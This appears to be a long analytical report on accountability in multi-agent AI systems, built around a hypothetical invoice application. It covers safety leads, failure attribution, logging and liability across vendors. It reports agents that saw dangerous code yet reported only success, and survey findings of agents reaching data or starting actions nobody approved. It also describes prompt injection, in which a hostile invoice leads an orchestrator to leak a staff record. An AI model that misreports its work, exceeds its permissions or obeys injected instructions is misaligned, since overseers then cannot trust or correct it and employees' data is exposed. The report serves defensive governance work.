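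A company could test this by giving the lead power to halt work but not to change it. In the invoice application, the lead could hold any payment or email until a person reviewed it, but couldn't create or alter one. If its only outputs were "hold" and "release", it would also have little chance to leak what it had read. An attacker who took control of it could delay payments or release bad ones, but couldn't start a payment to a new account.

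None of these studies tested a safety lead with only this power. The closest evidence, from the sepsis task, is discouraging, because reviewers could refuse to approve a module and their reviews still didn't close the gap. However, they reviewed one module at a time, whereas this lead would judge the finished payment. Too much caution would also be a problem, as it was with the over-strict validator in Safin and colleagues' study.

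Paliskara and colleagues had more success with a halt that didn't depend on an agent's judgement. In their tests of shared food orders and bookings, agents often checked out before reading one another's messages. The researchers reran failed attempts with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read them. With Claude Opus 5, 73 percent of these reruns honoured the user's request, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the block. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 percent. The invoice company could similarly set its payment software to block payment while any agent's query about the invoice is unanswered, but this would work only if agents raise queries.

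The lead could also have authority to decide what needs fixing while each agent keeps control of its own part. In the test with the shared computing budget, teams did better with a lead that only gave advice than with no lead. Those leads were also told to spend the budget where it did the most good, which may explain part of the improvement. In another test, where agents competed to get code changes into a software release, adding a lead without such instructions made the hardest case worse. The share of achievable value that the team delivered fell from 65 to 38 percent with Opus 5 and from 55 to 44 percent with Sonnet 5. An advisory lead for safety has not been tested.

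The lead could also have read-only access by default and receive a short-lived token to correct a single record once a person approved the correction. This would fit the delegation rules described earlier, but these studies didn't test it either, and it would help only if the person responded quickly enough.

The arrangement closest to the successful experiment would give the lead broad power only in a test copy of the application. The sepsis lead edited a program before any hospital could have used it, so its mistakes did no harm. The invoice company could let a lead change any agent's instructions in a test copy, then have a person approve the changes for the live system. This would preserve least privilege in the live system, where real money is at stake. The lead could catch a badly designed check this way, but not in time to stop a wrong invoice that the live system is already processing.

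A safety document requires no extra permissions. The company's document could state that no payment may exceed the purchase order and that any agent that notices a discrepancy must report it. In the sepsis task, a safety document recovered most of the gap on Mythos Preview, but less than half on Opus 4.7 and about a fifth on Opus 4.6. It would therefore be a poor substitute for other controls, though easy to add alongside them.

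To find out which of these arrangements works, the company could reuse its planted errors, choosing ones that several agents can see. It would give the same invoices to a single agent with all the relevant information, then to the team, then to the team with each kind of lead, and count how many errors led to a query or a hold. It should take these counts from the logs instead of asking the agents how responsible they felt. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that what agents said about their responsibility for a joint decision had little connection with how they behaved.

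## Attribution of a harm to an agent and to a person

After a real incident, unlike a test with a planted error, a company has to work backwards from the harm to find where the trouble began. Attribution means establishing which agent caused an outcome and for which principal it acted. Causal attribution means finding the step that produced the harm, and principal attribution means finding the person or organisation for whom the agent took that step. A company can do one without the other. For example, the mail server's log might show that the mail agent sent the leaked staff record but not whose task the agent was carrying out.

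### What makes a step decisive

Researchers usually define the cause of a failed run by what would have happened otherwise. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, give the common version. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, keep everything before it the same, and run the rest again. If the run now succeeds, step *t* was a decisive error, and the root cause is the earliest such step:

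*t*\* = min{*t* : correcting step *t* turns failure into success}

The inbox agent's summary is the root cause in the case of the misread scan, because the company would have paid the right amount if the summary had contained $6,400.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule, attributing the failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the error and missed it. If the company had told the records agent to compare each amount with the supplier's past invoices, the $9,400 payment would be the records agent's failure under this rule and the inbox agent's under the other. Both answers fit the same log because they differ over what the company could expect of each agent.

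Even with an agreed rule, causal attribution can fail because the record is incomplete, people can't recognise the decisive step, or no single step was decisive.

### Missing records

Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs, identifies the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Its logs include the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21 percent of these failures from such logs. They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures that includes the agents' inputs, prompts and tool logs. A model that could search the full record found the exact step in 30 percent of cases, but only 17 percent without the inputs and the description of the system. It named the right agent in 66 percent of cases with the full record and 54 percent without those parts.

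*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which parts of a record matter most. In their simulated workflows, one component picks the wrong item from a valid list, later components process that item correctly, and a final check finds the mistake. In the invoice application, the equivalent would be an orchestrator that picks the wrong invoice and a payments agent that pays it as instructed.

With the full record, five models found the origin of the error in 34 to 97 percent of cases. The researchers then kept only generic fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. The models still detected almost every failure, but they found its origin in at most 0.5 percent of cases. In 99 percent of cases they named the step where the damage occurred, which in the invoice application would mean blaming the payments agent. Removing only the record of what each component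 had chosen reduced every model's accuracy to zero.

An incomplete record can also lead to a false accusation. Zhu and Pu built pairs of records that looked identical to the model although the errors had begun in different places, so the only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When the records contained a lot of other detail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5 percent. Telling the models to rule out alternatives before naming an origin lowered the rate to 39 percent for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 5, but made no difference for DeepSeek or Qwen.

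### Steps that experts dispute

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the steps that caused trouble in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16 percent were marked by all three, and 56 percent were marked by just one. The experts often disagreed because they had different views of how the agents should have done the task. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code.

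Annotators find it even harder to agree on longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same responsible role 66 percent of the time and the same step 40 percent. In 38 percent of the pairs, their chosen steps were more than 20 steps apart.

The leaked staff record could cause a similar dispute. One reviewer might blame the orchestrator for failing to limit its request to the employee's department. Another might say that the orchestrator couldn't have predicted that the database would return the whole record, and blame the records agent for passing it all on.

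### A leak with two senders

Sometimes no single step is decisive. Suppose the payments agent splits the $24,000 invoice into three payments of $8,000 to stay under its limit. Without any one of them, the other two would still total $16,000.

The same puzzle can arise with several agents. Suppose the company adds a second mail agent, a hostile invoice leads the orchestrator to give the staff record to both mail agents, and both send it to the attacker. Given the earlier steps, the leak needed the records agent and at least one of the two mail agents.

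Under the "but for" test, an agent's action causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The leak would not have happened without the records agent, so its action counts as a cause. If either mail agent had been absent, the other would still have sent the record. Neither mail agent's action therefore counts as a cause, although the record couldn't have left the company without at least one of them.

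The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives each sender a share. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, and assign the leak to whichever agent makes it possible by joining. An agent's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which they could join:

share(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(agents up to and including *i*) − *v*(agents before *i*)]

Here *n* is the number of agents, and the sum covers all *n*! orders in which they can join, which is six for three agents. The function *v* is 1 for a group that can cause the leak and 0 for any other group.

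| Order of joining | Agent that makes the leak possible |
|---|---|
| Records, mail 1, mail 2 | Mail 1 |
| Records, mail 2, mail 1 | Mail 2 |
| Mail 1, records, mail 2 | Records |
| Mail 1, mail 2, records | Records |
| Mail 2, records, mail 1 | Records |
| Mail 2, mail 1, records | Records |

The records agent makes the leak possible in four of the six orders and each mail agent does so in one, so the records agent's share is 2/3 and each mail agent's share is 1/6.

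### What the shares can justify

The shares justify saying that both senders contributed, which the "but for" test does not show. They can also help the company decide what to repair first. The records agent has a high share because every route to this leak passes through it, so narrowing what it returns would prevent the leak however many mail agents there were.

These shares don't justify dividing blame or damages in the same proportions, because the formula measures how much the leak depended on each agent, not whether the agent did anything wrong. The records agent, for example, gets the largest share for returning the only kind of record the database could give it.

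The shares also depend on how the company divided the work among agents. With one mail agent, that agent and the records agent would each get 1/2. Adding an identical second mail agent lowers the mail agents' combined share to 1/3, although neither behaves better than the original. If shares determined payments, a vendor could reduce its bill by splitting one mail agent into two.

The shares also depend on which agents the company includes. The orchestrator, like the records agent, was necessary for the leak. If the company includes it, the orchestrator and the records agent get 5/12 each and the senders get 1/12 each. The records agent's share falls from 2/3 to 5/12, although the incident is the same.

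Finally, the example assumes that the company knows what each group of agents would have done. To find out, the company would have to rerun the application with different agents removed. Since models can behave differently from one run to the next, it would often get a probability of a leak instead of a clear yes or no.

### How well models find the cause

Reading long records is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Experts in a study by In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes for each of the longer runs, which averaged 33 steps. In the original Who&When tests in 2025, the best accuracy for automated methods was 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is a coarser measure, because a method can choose the wrong step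 and still name the right agent.

Results have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) uses a model to map which earlier steps each step drew information from, then traces suspicious steps in both directions. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooks a film while comparing two lists, and a later step reports five shared films instead of six. *DeFA* correctly identifies the comparison as the decisive step.

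| Failed runs | Average steps | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 22 | Best in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | 22 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text sample | 7.5 | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, text test set | 7.5 | Jin and colleagues | Not reported | 91.4% |
| LongRCA | 156 | Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% |

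Better models account for part of the progress on Who&When. When Deng and colleagues reran the 2025 methods with the newer model they used for their own best result, the highest scores were 62.5 percent for identifying the agent and 31.5 percent for identifying the step.

The scores above 80 percent are a poor guide to what a company should expect. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each created by inserting an error into a run that had been going well, so every run has a known fault. Jin and colleagues' method, which analyses a model's internal activity as the model processes the record, was also trained on failures from that collection. When trained on other data, it found the exact step in 45 percent of cases on one part of Who&When and 33 percent on the other.

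The LongRCA failures arose naturally, as failures in a company's own system would. Always naming the most common culprit for each type of task would have scored 40 percent, so even the 51 percent for naming the right role is less impressive than it looks. A later method, *CoLFA* (2026), improved step accuracy on Who&When and LongRCA by only 1.8 to 3.3 percent over the best competitor in each test, though it used far less computation.

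In and colleagues argue that such tests make models look worse than they are, because they accept one answer where experts would accept several. They scored models on whether they prioritized the steps that most experts had marked, and every model did far better than chance. Combining models from different families worked best. These results suggest using the output as a shortlist for a person to check. On one part of TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues' method ranked the decisive step first in 36 percent of cases and among its top five in 78 percent.

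A model that can investigate may also do better than one that only reads. *Verifying the Verifiers* examined whether failures in a software test were the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. The best judge, which could run code, agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with one another (0.83 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Weaker models attributed failures to the task too often and produced plausible arguments that the agent was not at fault.

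### Rerunning the failure

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished record can't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. In one safety test they examined, 84.9 percent of successful attacks had reached the agent through responses from online services, but 84.6 percent of the test's tasks delivered the attack that way. The first figure is therefore little evidence that such responses are especially dangerous. Similarly, the inbox agent would appear in every record of a wrong payment because it reads every invoice.

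They recommend restoring the application to a saved point, changing only the suspected cause, and letting it continue. To find out whether the attacker's request caused the leak, the company could delete that request from the inbox agent's summary and see whether the record still went out. It would need a dummy mail server so that the test didn't leak the record again.

The restored copy has to behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools failed at random, then compared each restored copy with the live run. Of the 24, 9 diverged when the tool failure rate was 5 percent, and 20 diverged when it was 20 percent. Copies of the same state agreed with one another, so comparing copies wouldn't have exposed the problem. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring that as well removed every divergence.

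The test involved no language model, and the divergences never changed the final result, so the test doesn't show how often reruns would mislead a company. Exact replay may also be impossible with a vendor-hosted model. The company would then have to run each version many times and compare how often the harm occurs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding reruns raised step accuracy only from 30 to 33 percent.

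### The link to a person

Finding the step that caused a harm doesn't establish whose task the agent was performing. *Delegation Without Trust* requires every privileged action to be linked to a person's grant of power. Shared service accounts, agents with several users, and borrowed credentials can break that link.

If both mail agents use one service account, the mail server's log lists the same sender for both messages. The company can't tell from the log which agent sent each message or which person that agent was serving. If each agent had its own account, the log would identify the agent but still not the person.

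An agent with several users can combine their instructions in a single action. Suppose a clerk tells the orchestrator to clear the backlog, and the finance manager tells it in the same conversation to treat one supplier as urgent. A payment to that supplier may depend on both instructions, so a log that records only one name would be misleading. If the agent keeps a memory between runs, a clerk's note from Monday might also influence a payment in a run the manager starts on Friday.

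When an agent uses a person's password or other credential, its actions can be wrongly attributed to that person, such as a clerk who was at lunch at the time. The same misattribution arises at every hand-off if agents pass one credential along unchanged.

Even if the company could trace the harm to a person, that person would be the clerk and not the attacker, so the company also needs to know what each agent had read.

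### What a usable record contains

For each step, a usable record identifies the agent instance, model version, principal and scope, and includes the inputs received and the action taken. The next table shows what the company might record when the records agent returns the staff record.

| Field | Example entry | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | Records agent, second running copy | Which copy acted? |
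| Model version | Vendor A's model, November release | Did an update change the behaviour? |
| Principal | The clerk who started the run | Whose task was it? |
| Scope | Check employees named in today's invoices | Did the action go beyond the task? |
| Inputs received | Orchestrator's request, with the invoice as its source | What prompted the action? |
| Action taken | Returned the whole staff record to the orchestrator | What did the agent do? |

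The entries need a shared run number and a fixed order so the company can connect them. Chen and colleagues also keep each agent's prompts and list of tools, the system design, and the raw exchange with every tool. Without the prompts, a reviewer couldn't tell whether checking the amount was the records agent's job.

Ordinary software should write the record, because an agent's own account may be wrong or incomplete. *Delegation Without Trust* also calls for a tamper-evident log, in which later changes can be detected. It found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen didn't provide one by default.

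### Whether complete logs settle responsibility

If a company had all these fields for every step, it could reconstruct almost everything its agents did, but that would not always settle who was responsible. In the case of the two mail agents, the company already knows every relevant fact, and the "but for" test and the Shapley value still give different answers about the senders. More logging can't resolve that difference. It also can't determine who must answer for the leak, because that depends on the duties that people and companies have.

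Logs also record actions better than omissions. If the records agent lets an unusual amount pass, the log entry looks the same whether the model overlooked the amount or treated it as another agent's responsibility.

The model's stated reasoning may not fill this gap, because it is more text the model produced, not a direct record of the process that led to the action. Triedman and colleagues saw agents recognise dangerous code and then report only success. If the records agent wrote that it returned the whole file because the orchestrator had asked for it, the company could test this by rerunning the step with a narrower request. If the agent still returned everything, the stated reason would be a poor explanation.

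Some of the evidence may belong to other companies. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those that several organisations share under agreed rules, and those with no central authority. An organisation can inspect and control the whole system by itself only in the first kind. If the invoice company bought its inbox agent as a finished service, it might receive each summary but have no record of how the agent produced it. The vendor might have that record but not know what the payments agent did next. The two companies would have to agree beforehand on a common run number, how long to keep logs, and who may see them after an incident.

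Privacy is a further obstacle. A complete log of the leak would contain the staff record again, along with everything else the agents had read, so anyone with access to the log could get around the database's access list. Blanking out all the content isn't a good solution, because in Zhu and Pu's tests the models then found the origin at most 0.5 percent of the time, and never on real failures from TraceElephant.

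Removing only the inputs and results of tools worked much better. The models still found the origin in 81 to 100 percent of the simulated cases, and four of the five did at least as well as with the full record. The invoice company could therefore log that the records agent returned a particular employee's whole file, without copying the salary or address into the log. However, Zhu and Pu simulated only errors that began with a wrong choice, and some errors lie in the content. To investigate the misread invoice, the company would need the original scan, which it could keep in a separate store with tighter access and a deletion date.

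## Accountability inside the organisation that runs the agents

A good log can show that the inbox agent misread $6,400 as $9,400, but the agent can't be held accountable for the mistake because it has no job or money to lose. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability don't deter agents, and conclude that an identifiable party should be accountable for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it.

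Accountability is a named party's duty to explain an outcome, correct it and bear consequences for it. Causal responsibility means having produced the outcome, and liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. The three often do not fall on the same party. The inbox agent's misreading caused the overpayment, but the head of accounts may be accountable for it without having handled the invoice. The company owes nobody compensation, because the $3,000 it lost was its own. If the application leaks a staff record, however, the company may be liable to the employee.

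A company can establish what caused an incident only after it happens, but it can decide who is accountable beforehand. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching accountability to roles, such as a system's owner or the holder of an approval power, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive actor afterwards. Someone can then be held accountable for the leak through two mail agents even if nobody can determine how much each agent contributed.

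### Why responsibility can go missing

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. In the invoice application, one team configured the inbox agent, another wrote the records agent's instructions, a manager set the $10,000 limit and a clerk started the run. Thompson argued that officials still answer for their own contributions to a shared decision, unless they acted under compulsion or couldn't reasonably have known what they were contributing to. This principle is less useful when every contribution was reasonable, as when someone let the mail agent write to suppliers.

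In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that makers and operators are responsible for a machine because they control it. If a machine learns, neither can fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either. Language models fit this description, since nobody at the invoice company wrote a rule for reading smudged figures. The usual reply is that people still control whether to use an unpredictable machine and what to let it do. The company couldn't have predicted this particular error, but it could have expected the agent to misread some invoices, and could have checked the amounts. I don't have such an easy answer for a kind of failure that nobody had seen before.

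*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but here a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. However, some operators do have the time, information and power to prevent a harm and fail to use them, so a company has to find out what the person could have done.

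### Five candidates for one wrong payment

In another version of the $9,400 payment example, each agent has an owner on the company's staff, and an accounts supervisor has to approve every payment. The supervisor's screen shows the supplier, the amount and the words "all checks passed", but not the invoice or the purchase order.

| Candidate | Could they explain the payment? | Could they have prevented it? |
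|---|---|---|
| Owner of the inbox agent | Only the misreading | Partly, by sending unclear scans to a person |
| Owner of the assembled application | Yes, from the combined logs | Yes, by adding a comparison with the purchase order |
| Clerk who made the request | No | Only by not starting the run |
| Supervisor who approved the payment | Only what the screen showed | Only by looking up the invoice or the order |
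| Owner of the payment system | Only that a valid request arrived | Yes, by refusing payments that don't match an order |

The inbox agent's owner should answer for how often it misreads scans. But the owners of the records and payments agents can truthfully say that their agents did what the company specified. No agent's task included a comparison with the purchase order, so if the company asks only the agents' owners, nobody answers for that missing check.

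The clerk is a poor candidate for accountability, despite being the principal in the log, because they only started the morning run. They would be more accountable if they had given a misleading instruction or ignored a warning.

The supervisor is likely to take the blame because the company could point to a recorded approval, even though the screen left out the one comparison that would have exposed the error. If the screen had shown $9,400 beside an order for $6,400, the supervisor would have had much less of an excuse.

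The owner of the payment system could have stopped the payment, but a system that serves many applications can't easily include a rule for each one's purpose. The case for holding the system's owner accountable is stronger for the leaked staff record, because the owner of the staff database could have offered the records agent a narrower view of the data.

Only the owner of the assembled application could both explain the whole payment and correct the process behind it. But that owner can't improve how vendor B's model reads smudges, so it would be unreasonable to hold them alone responsible for everything. A workable arrangement is for the application's owner to answer to the company's leaders for the payment, while the other owners answer to the application's owner for their parts.

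### The argument for an owner of the whole

The case for such an owner doesn't depend on this one payment:

1. Some harms come from the combination of agents and belong to no single component.
2. People should answer for what they can change.
3. Only whoever connects the agents can change the combination.
4. Therefore, whoever connects the agents should answer for the harms that come from the combination.

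"Whoever connects the agents" could mean the engineer who configured the links or the manager who decided the company should have them. The manager fits the argument better, since an engineer usually can't insist on removing a link that the business wants. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) quotes a similar view from Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio. Nandakumara would make the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for the guardrails, including what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it.

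Foreseeing the leak of the staff record required knowledge of the whole application, because the records agent's owner had no particular reason to know what the mail agent could do. This is a reason not to attribute the harm to any one component, although a critic might object that hindsight can usually find a faulty one, in this case the records agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, recommends looking for such dangers with System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst lists the actions that each part of a system can take and asks under what conditions each would be dangerous. For example, paying an invoice is dangerous when the amount exceeds the order, so the analyst then asks who compares the two.

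The claim that people should answer for what they can change is more plausible if it concerns the person whose job includes making the change, whether or not that person is to blame. Otherwise, it seems too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. The chief executive could shut the application down and vendor B could train a better model, but neither seems the right one to explain a $3,000 overpayment. Leaders, meanwhile, often answer for staff whose actions they couldn't have prevented. The accountable person also needs real power to make changes. An owner who can't delay a launch, cut a link or pay for an extra check is a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they can't control.

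It is an exaggeration to say that only whoever connects the agents has control, because the owner of the staff database can also break the harmful combination by refusing access. But the database receives requests without their purpose, so its owner may not know that a combination exists. A safer claim is that whoever connects the agents has the most complete control. This supports a weaker conclusion, that the application's owner should answer first but not alone.

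Accountability is harder to assign when agents find one another at run time, because it may seem that nobody connected them. In Costello's attack on ServiceNow's agents, the platform had put them in one team by default. Even there, somebody allowed discovery or left it switched on, and could have limited it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of trusted agents and refusing access to any agent that isn't in it. The drug company MSD restricts agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's platform by default, according to a case study in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's official guidance. Such limits give up some of the convenience of discovery so that somebody can take responsibility for the combination of agents.

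Employees can also connect software without telling anyone. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a survey of American and British employees conducted for BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft. In the survey, 49 percent of employees used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. The figure covers all AI tools, so it doesn't show how many employees connect agents. An employee who connected an agent without telling anyone would have to answer for doing so, and the company's leaders would have to answer for leaving it possible.

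The argument applies only when one company runs all the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation may believe it governs every agent in a system when a supplier or customer runs one of them. If the packaging firm's agent replied to the mail agent's messages, neither company would control the combination. The application's owner could still answer for what the application accepts and sends, but claims between the two companies would depend on contracts and the courts.

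### What official guidance asks for

None of the official documents below would legally require the invoice company to name an owner. Singapore launched its framework in January 2026, according to the announcement by its digital ministry, MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The May version drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. The table compares it with the Australian report by Reid and colleagues, the six agencies' joint guidance and the concept paper from NIST's NCCoE.

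| Guidance | Who answers for an agent | Who answers for the assembled application | When a person should approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | A user, a department or a supervising agent | A "use case owner", in one case study | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |
| Reid and colleagues | A named owner | A role chosen in advance | Before high-impact, irreversible, external or novel actions, or when confidence is low |
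| Australian Signals Directorate | Whoever the organisation's policy names | Whoever the organisation's policy names | Before high-impact actions, as designers or operators decide |
| NCCoE | Proposes a link to a user | No specific role | Asks how to link approvals to identities |

Under Singapore's framework, organisations and the people who oversee agents are accountable for what the agents do. In its example of how a company might divide the work, leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams set baseline protections, and users follow the rules and report problems. This division covers most of the necessary tasks, but it doesn't make one person responsible for the application as a whole.

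A case study from the accounting firm PwC Singapore fills that gap. The firm's application uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A use case owner remains accountable for responsible use and proper human oversight, while others assess the risks, maintain the software and review the drafts. The framework's option of tying an agent's identity to a supervising agent is less helpful. If the invoice company tied the records agent to the orchestrator, it would still need to tie the orchestrator to a person.

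Reid and colleagues want each agent's ID linked to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. For the system as a whole, they offer several possible roles and leave the choice to the organisation.

The joint guidance describes a case much like the wrong payment, in which several agents work together to approve payments, an error occurs, and fragmented logs make it hard to determine which component or design choice caused it. The guidance recommends that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but it does not recommend a particular role to hold them. It is stricter about whether to use agents, recommending them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An application that reads staff records and pays suppliers would probably not qualify.

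American guidance is less helpful on ownership. The NCCoE's paper proposes linking agents to specific users to maintain accountability. In the invoice application, that would identify the clerk, the person least able to do anything about the payment. The paper is an early draft that consists mostly of questions, including how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorization. It does not cover external agents from untrusted sources.

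NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, such as preserving evidence and coordinating with affected parties. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a control incident as agents taking significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. Actions that an attacker directed don't count as uninstructed, so the definition would exclude the leak caused by an invoice containing an attacker's instructions. A company that copied this definition into its own procedures would need a separate one for prompt injection.

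NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists future work that includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans a set of security controls for systems with several agents.

### Why human approval weakens with volume

Singapore's framework gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that may need a person's approval. The invoice company could comply by having its supervisor approve every payment. But if there are 240 payments a day and a careful check takes two minutes, the checks take eight hours. A supervisor who has two hours for them can spend only 30 seconds on each.

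Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation. Reviewers who see one correct payment after another start to trust the system and stop forming their own view, a tendency known as automation bias. Repeated requests also tire them, and over time they may lose the skills to recognise an error. The approval step can stop working long before anyone discovers a wrong payment.

Two simple warning signs are a low override rate, which is the share of proposed actions that reviewers reject or change, and very short response times. IMDA recommends tracking both and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself, however. If reviewers can only accept or reject, it is:

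override rate = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Here *e* is the share of payments that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong payments that the reviewer rejects, and *f* is the share of correct payments that the reviewer rejects. When *f* is zero, the override rate is 0.9 percent if 1 percent of payments are wrong and the reviewer rejects 90 percent of them. It is also 0.9 percent if 5 percent are wrong and the reviewer rejects only 18 percent of them, so the rate alone does not show whether the reviewer is careful.

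Planting errors measures *d* directly. Suppose the company adds 50 wrong payments to the supervisor's queue over a month, and the supervisor rejects 20 of them. The estimated detection rate is 40 percent, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 28 and 54 percent. If the supervisor also rejected eight real payments that were wrong, there were probably about 20 such payments in total (8 / 0.4), of which about 12 went through. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The payment software must discard any planted payments that the supervisor approves.

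Reid and colleagues suggest comparing how many errors reviewers catch when they have enough time with how many they catch under their normal workload. A supervisor who catches 90 percent of errors when unhurried and 40 percent on an ordinary day has too many payments to review. If the figure is 40 percent in both conditions, the screen or the training is more likely to be at fault.

Once a company knows how much its reviewers can handle, it can set a limit on their workload. Reid and colleagues propose that the system slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers when the workload exceeds that limit. They also want reviewers to be able to stop an agent and reverse its actions, since people who can only click "approve" have little control. IMDA adds that the system should refuse an action by default when no reviewer is available.

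Organisations can also reduce the load by reserving approval for riskier work. Dayos, a software company in one of the framework's case studies, sorted its IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

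Supplier payments don't fit Dayos's automatic group, because the company can't easily get the money back. But a person has, in a sense, already approved most of them by placing an order for a certain amount. The purchase-order check could therefore send the supervisor only the payments that don't match an order. If 5 percent of the 240 payments didn't match, the supervisor would have 12 to review, including the $9,400 payment, and could spend ten minutes on each.

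This would miss an invoice that matches its order when the goods never arrived, so the company would need a record of deliveries as well. Reid and colleagues also recommend leaving some ordinary decisions to people, which helps them keep the skills they need for the difficult ones. It would then be fair to hold the supervisor accountable for the 12 decisions and the application's owner accountable for the rule that selected them.

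### What companies reported in 2026

Surveys suggest that many companies cannot keep track of everything they let their agents do. Zorz reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70 percent of whom let AI make decisions and take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier. Eighty-four percent claimed they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent takes.

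Agents also exceeded their intended scope. About a quarter of respondents had seen AI connect to a system without security approval, about a quarter had seen it reach data it shouldn't have, and about a quarter had seen it start an action nobody had approved. These groups may overlap. Yet when respondents named their two main controls for AI, the fewest, about a quarter, chose explicitly defining what an agent may do. Nandakumara says this is because limits are hard to write for a new agent and people don't want to disrupt useful work. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

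Proving what an agent did is another weak point. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February. Stojan reports that only 26 percent were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident, although 97 percent expected a serious security or fraud incident involving agents within a year. Their expectation is a poor guide to how likely such incidents are, but their lack of confidence is consistent with the small share of companies that can audit every action.

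Stojan also cites a note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which reports that 43 percent of organisations use shared service accounts for agents, 31 percent let agents work under a person's identity, and 68 percent can't reliably distinguish agents' actions from people's in their logs. These figures are rough because the note combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods. The note is also labelled as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed.

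All of these numbers are self-reported, and they don't separate companies with one agent from those with several connected agents. They also don't show whether companies that name owners for their agents suffer less harm. Nandakumara thinks that an agent without a named owner shouldn't be in production, and adds that financial regulators in Britain and Australia already expect a named person to answer for AI outcomes. Naming an owner takes little effort, but even a clearly assigned owner may be unable to explain a wrong payment if the company can't audit every action.

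## Legal responsibility when several companies supply the chain

Even a well-run company can't audit another company's logs. Vendors A and B supply the models in the invoice application, and many companies also buy agents, tools and integration from outside suppliers. Liability could then fall on any of several companies, each of which may know only part of what happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is uncertain whether existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI, partly because so many parties share responsibility.

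### Who can see and change what

Suppose the invoice company buys its inbox agent from a small firm, and the agent runs on vendor B's model. An integrator, a firm that assembles other firms' products, connects all five agents. The table shows what each party would typically see and control, though contracts can change this.

| Party | In the invoice application | What it can see | What it can change |
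|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Vendors A and B | Text that its model receives and produces | The model's training and updates |
| Agent vendor | Seller of the inbox agent | Its own agent's instructions and logs | That agent's instructions, tools and filters |
| Integrator | Firm that connected the agents | The design and test results | Links and checks, while its contract lasts |
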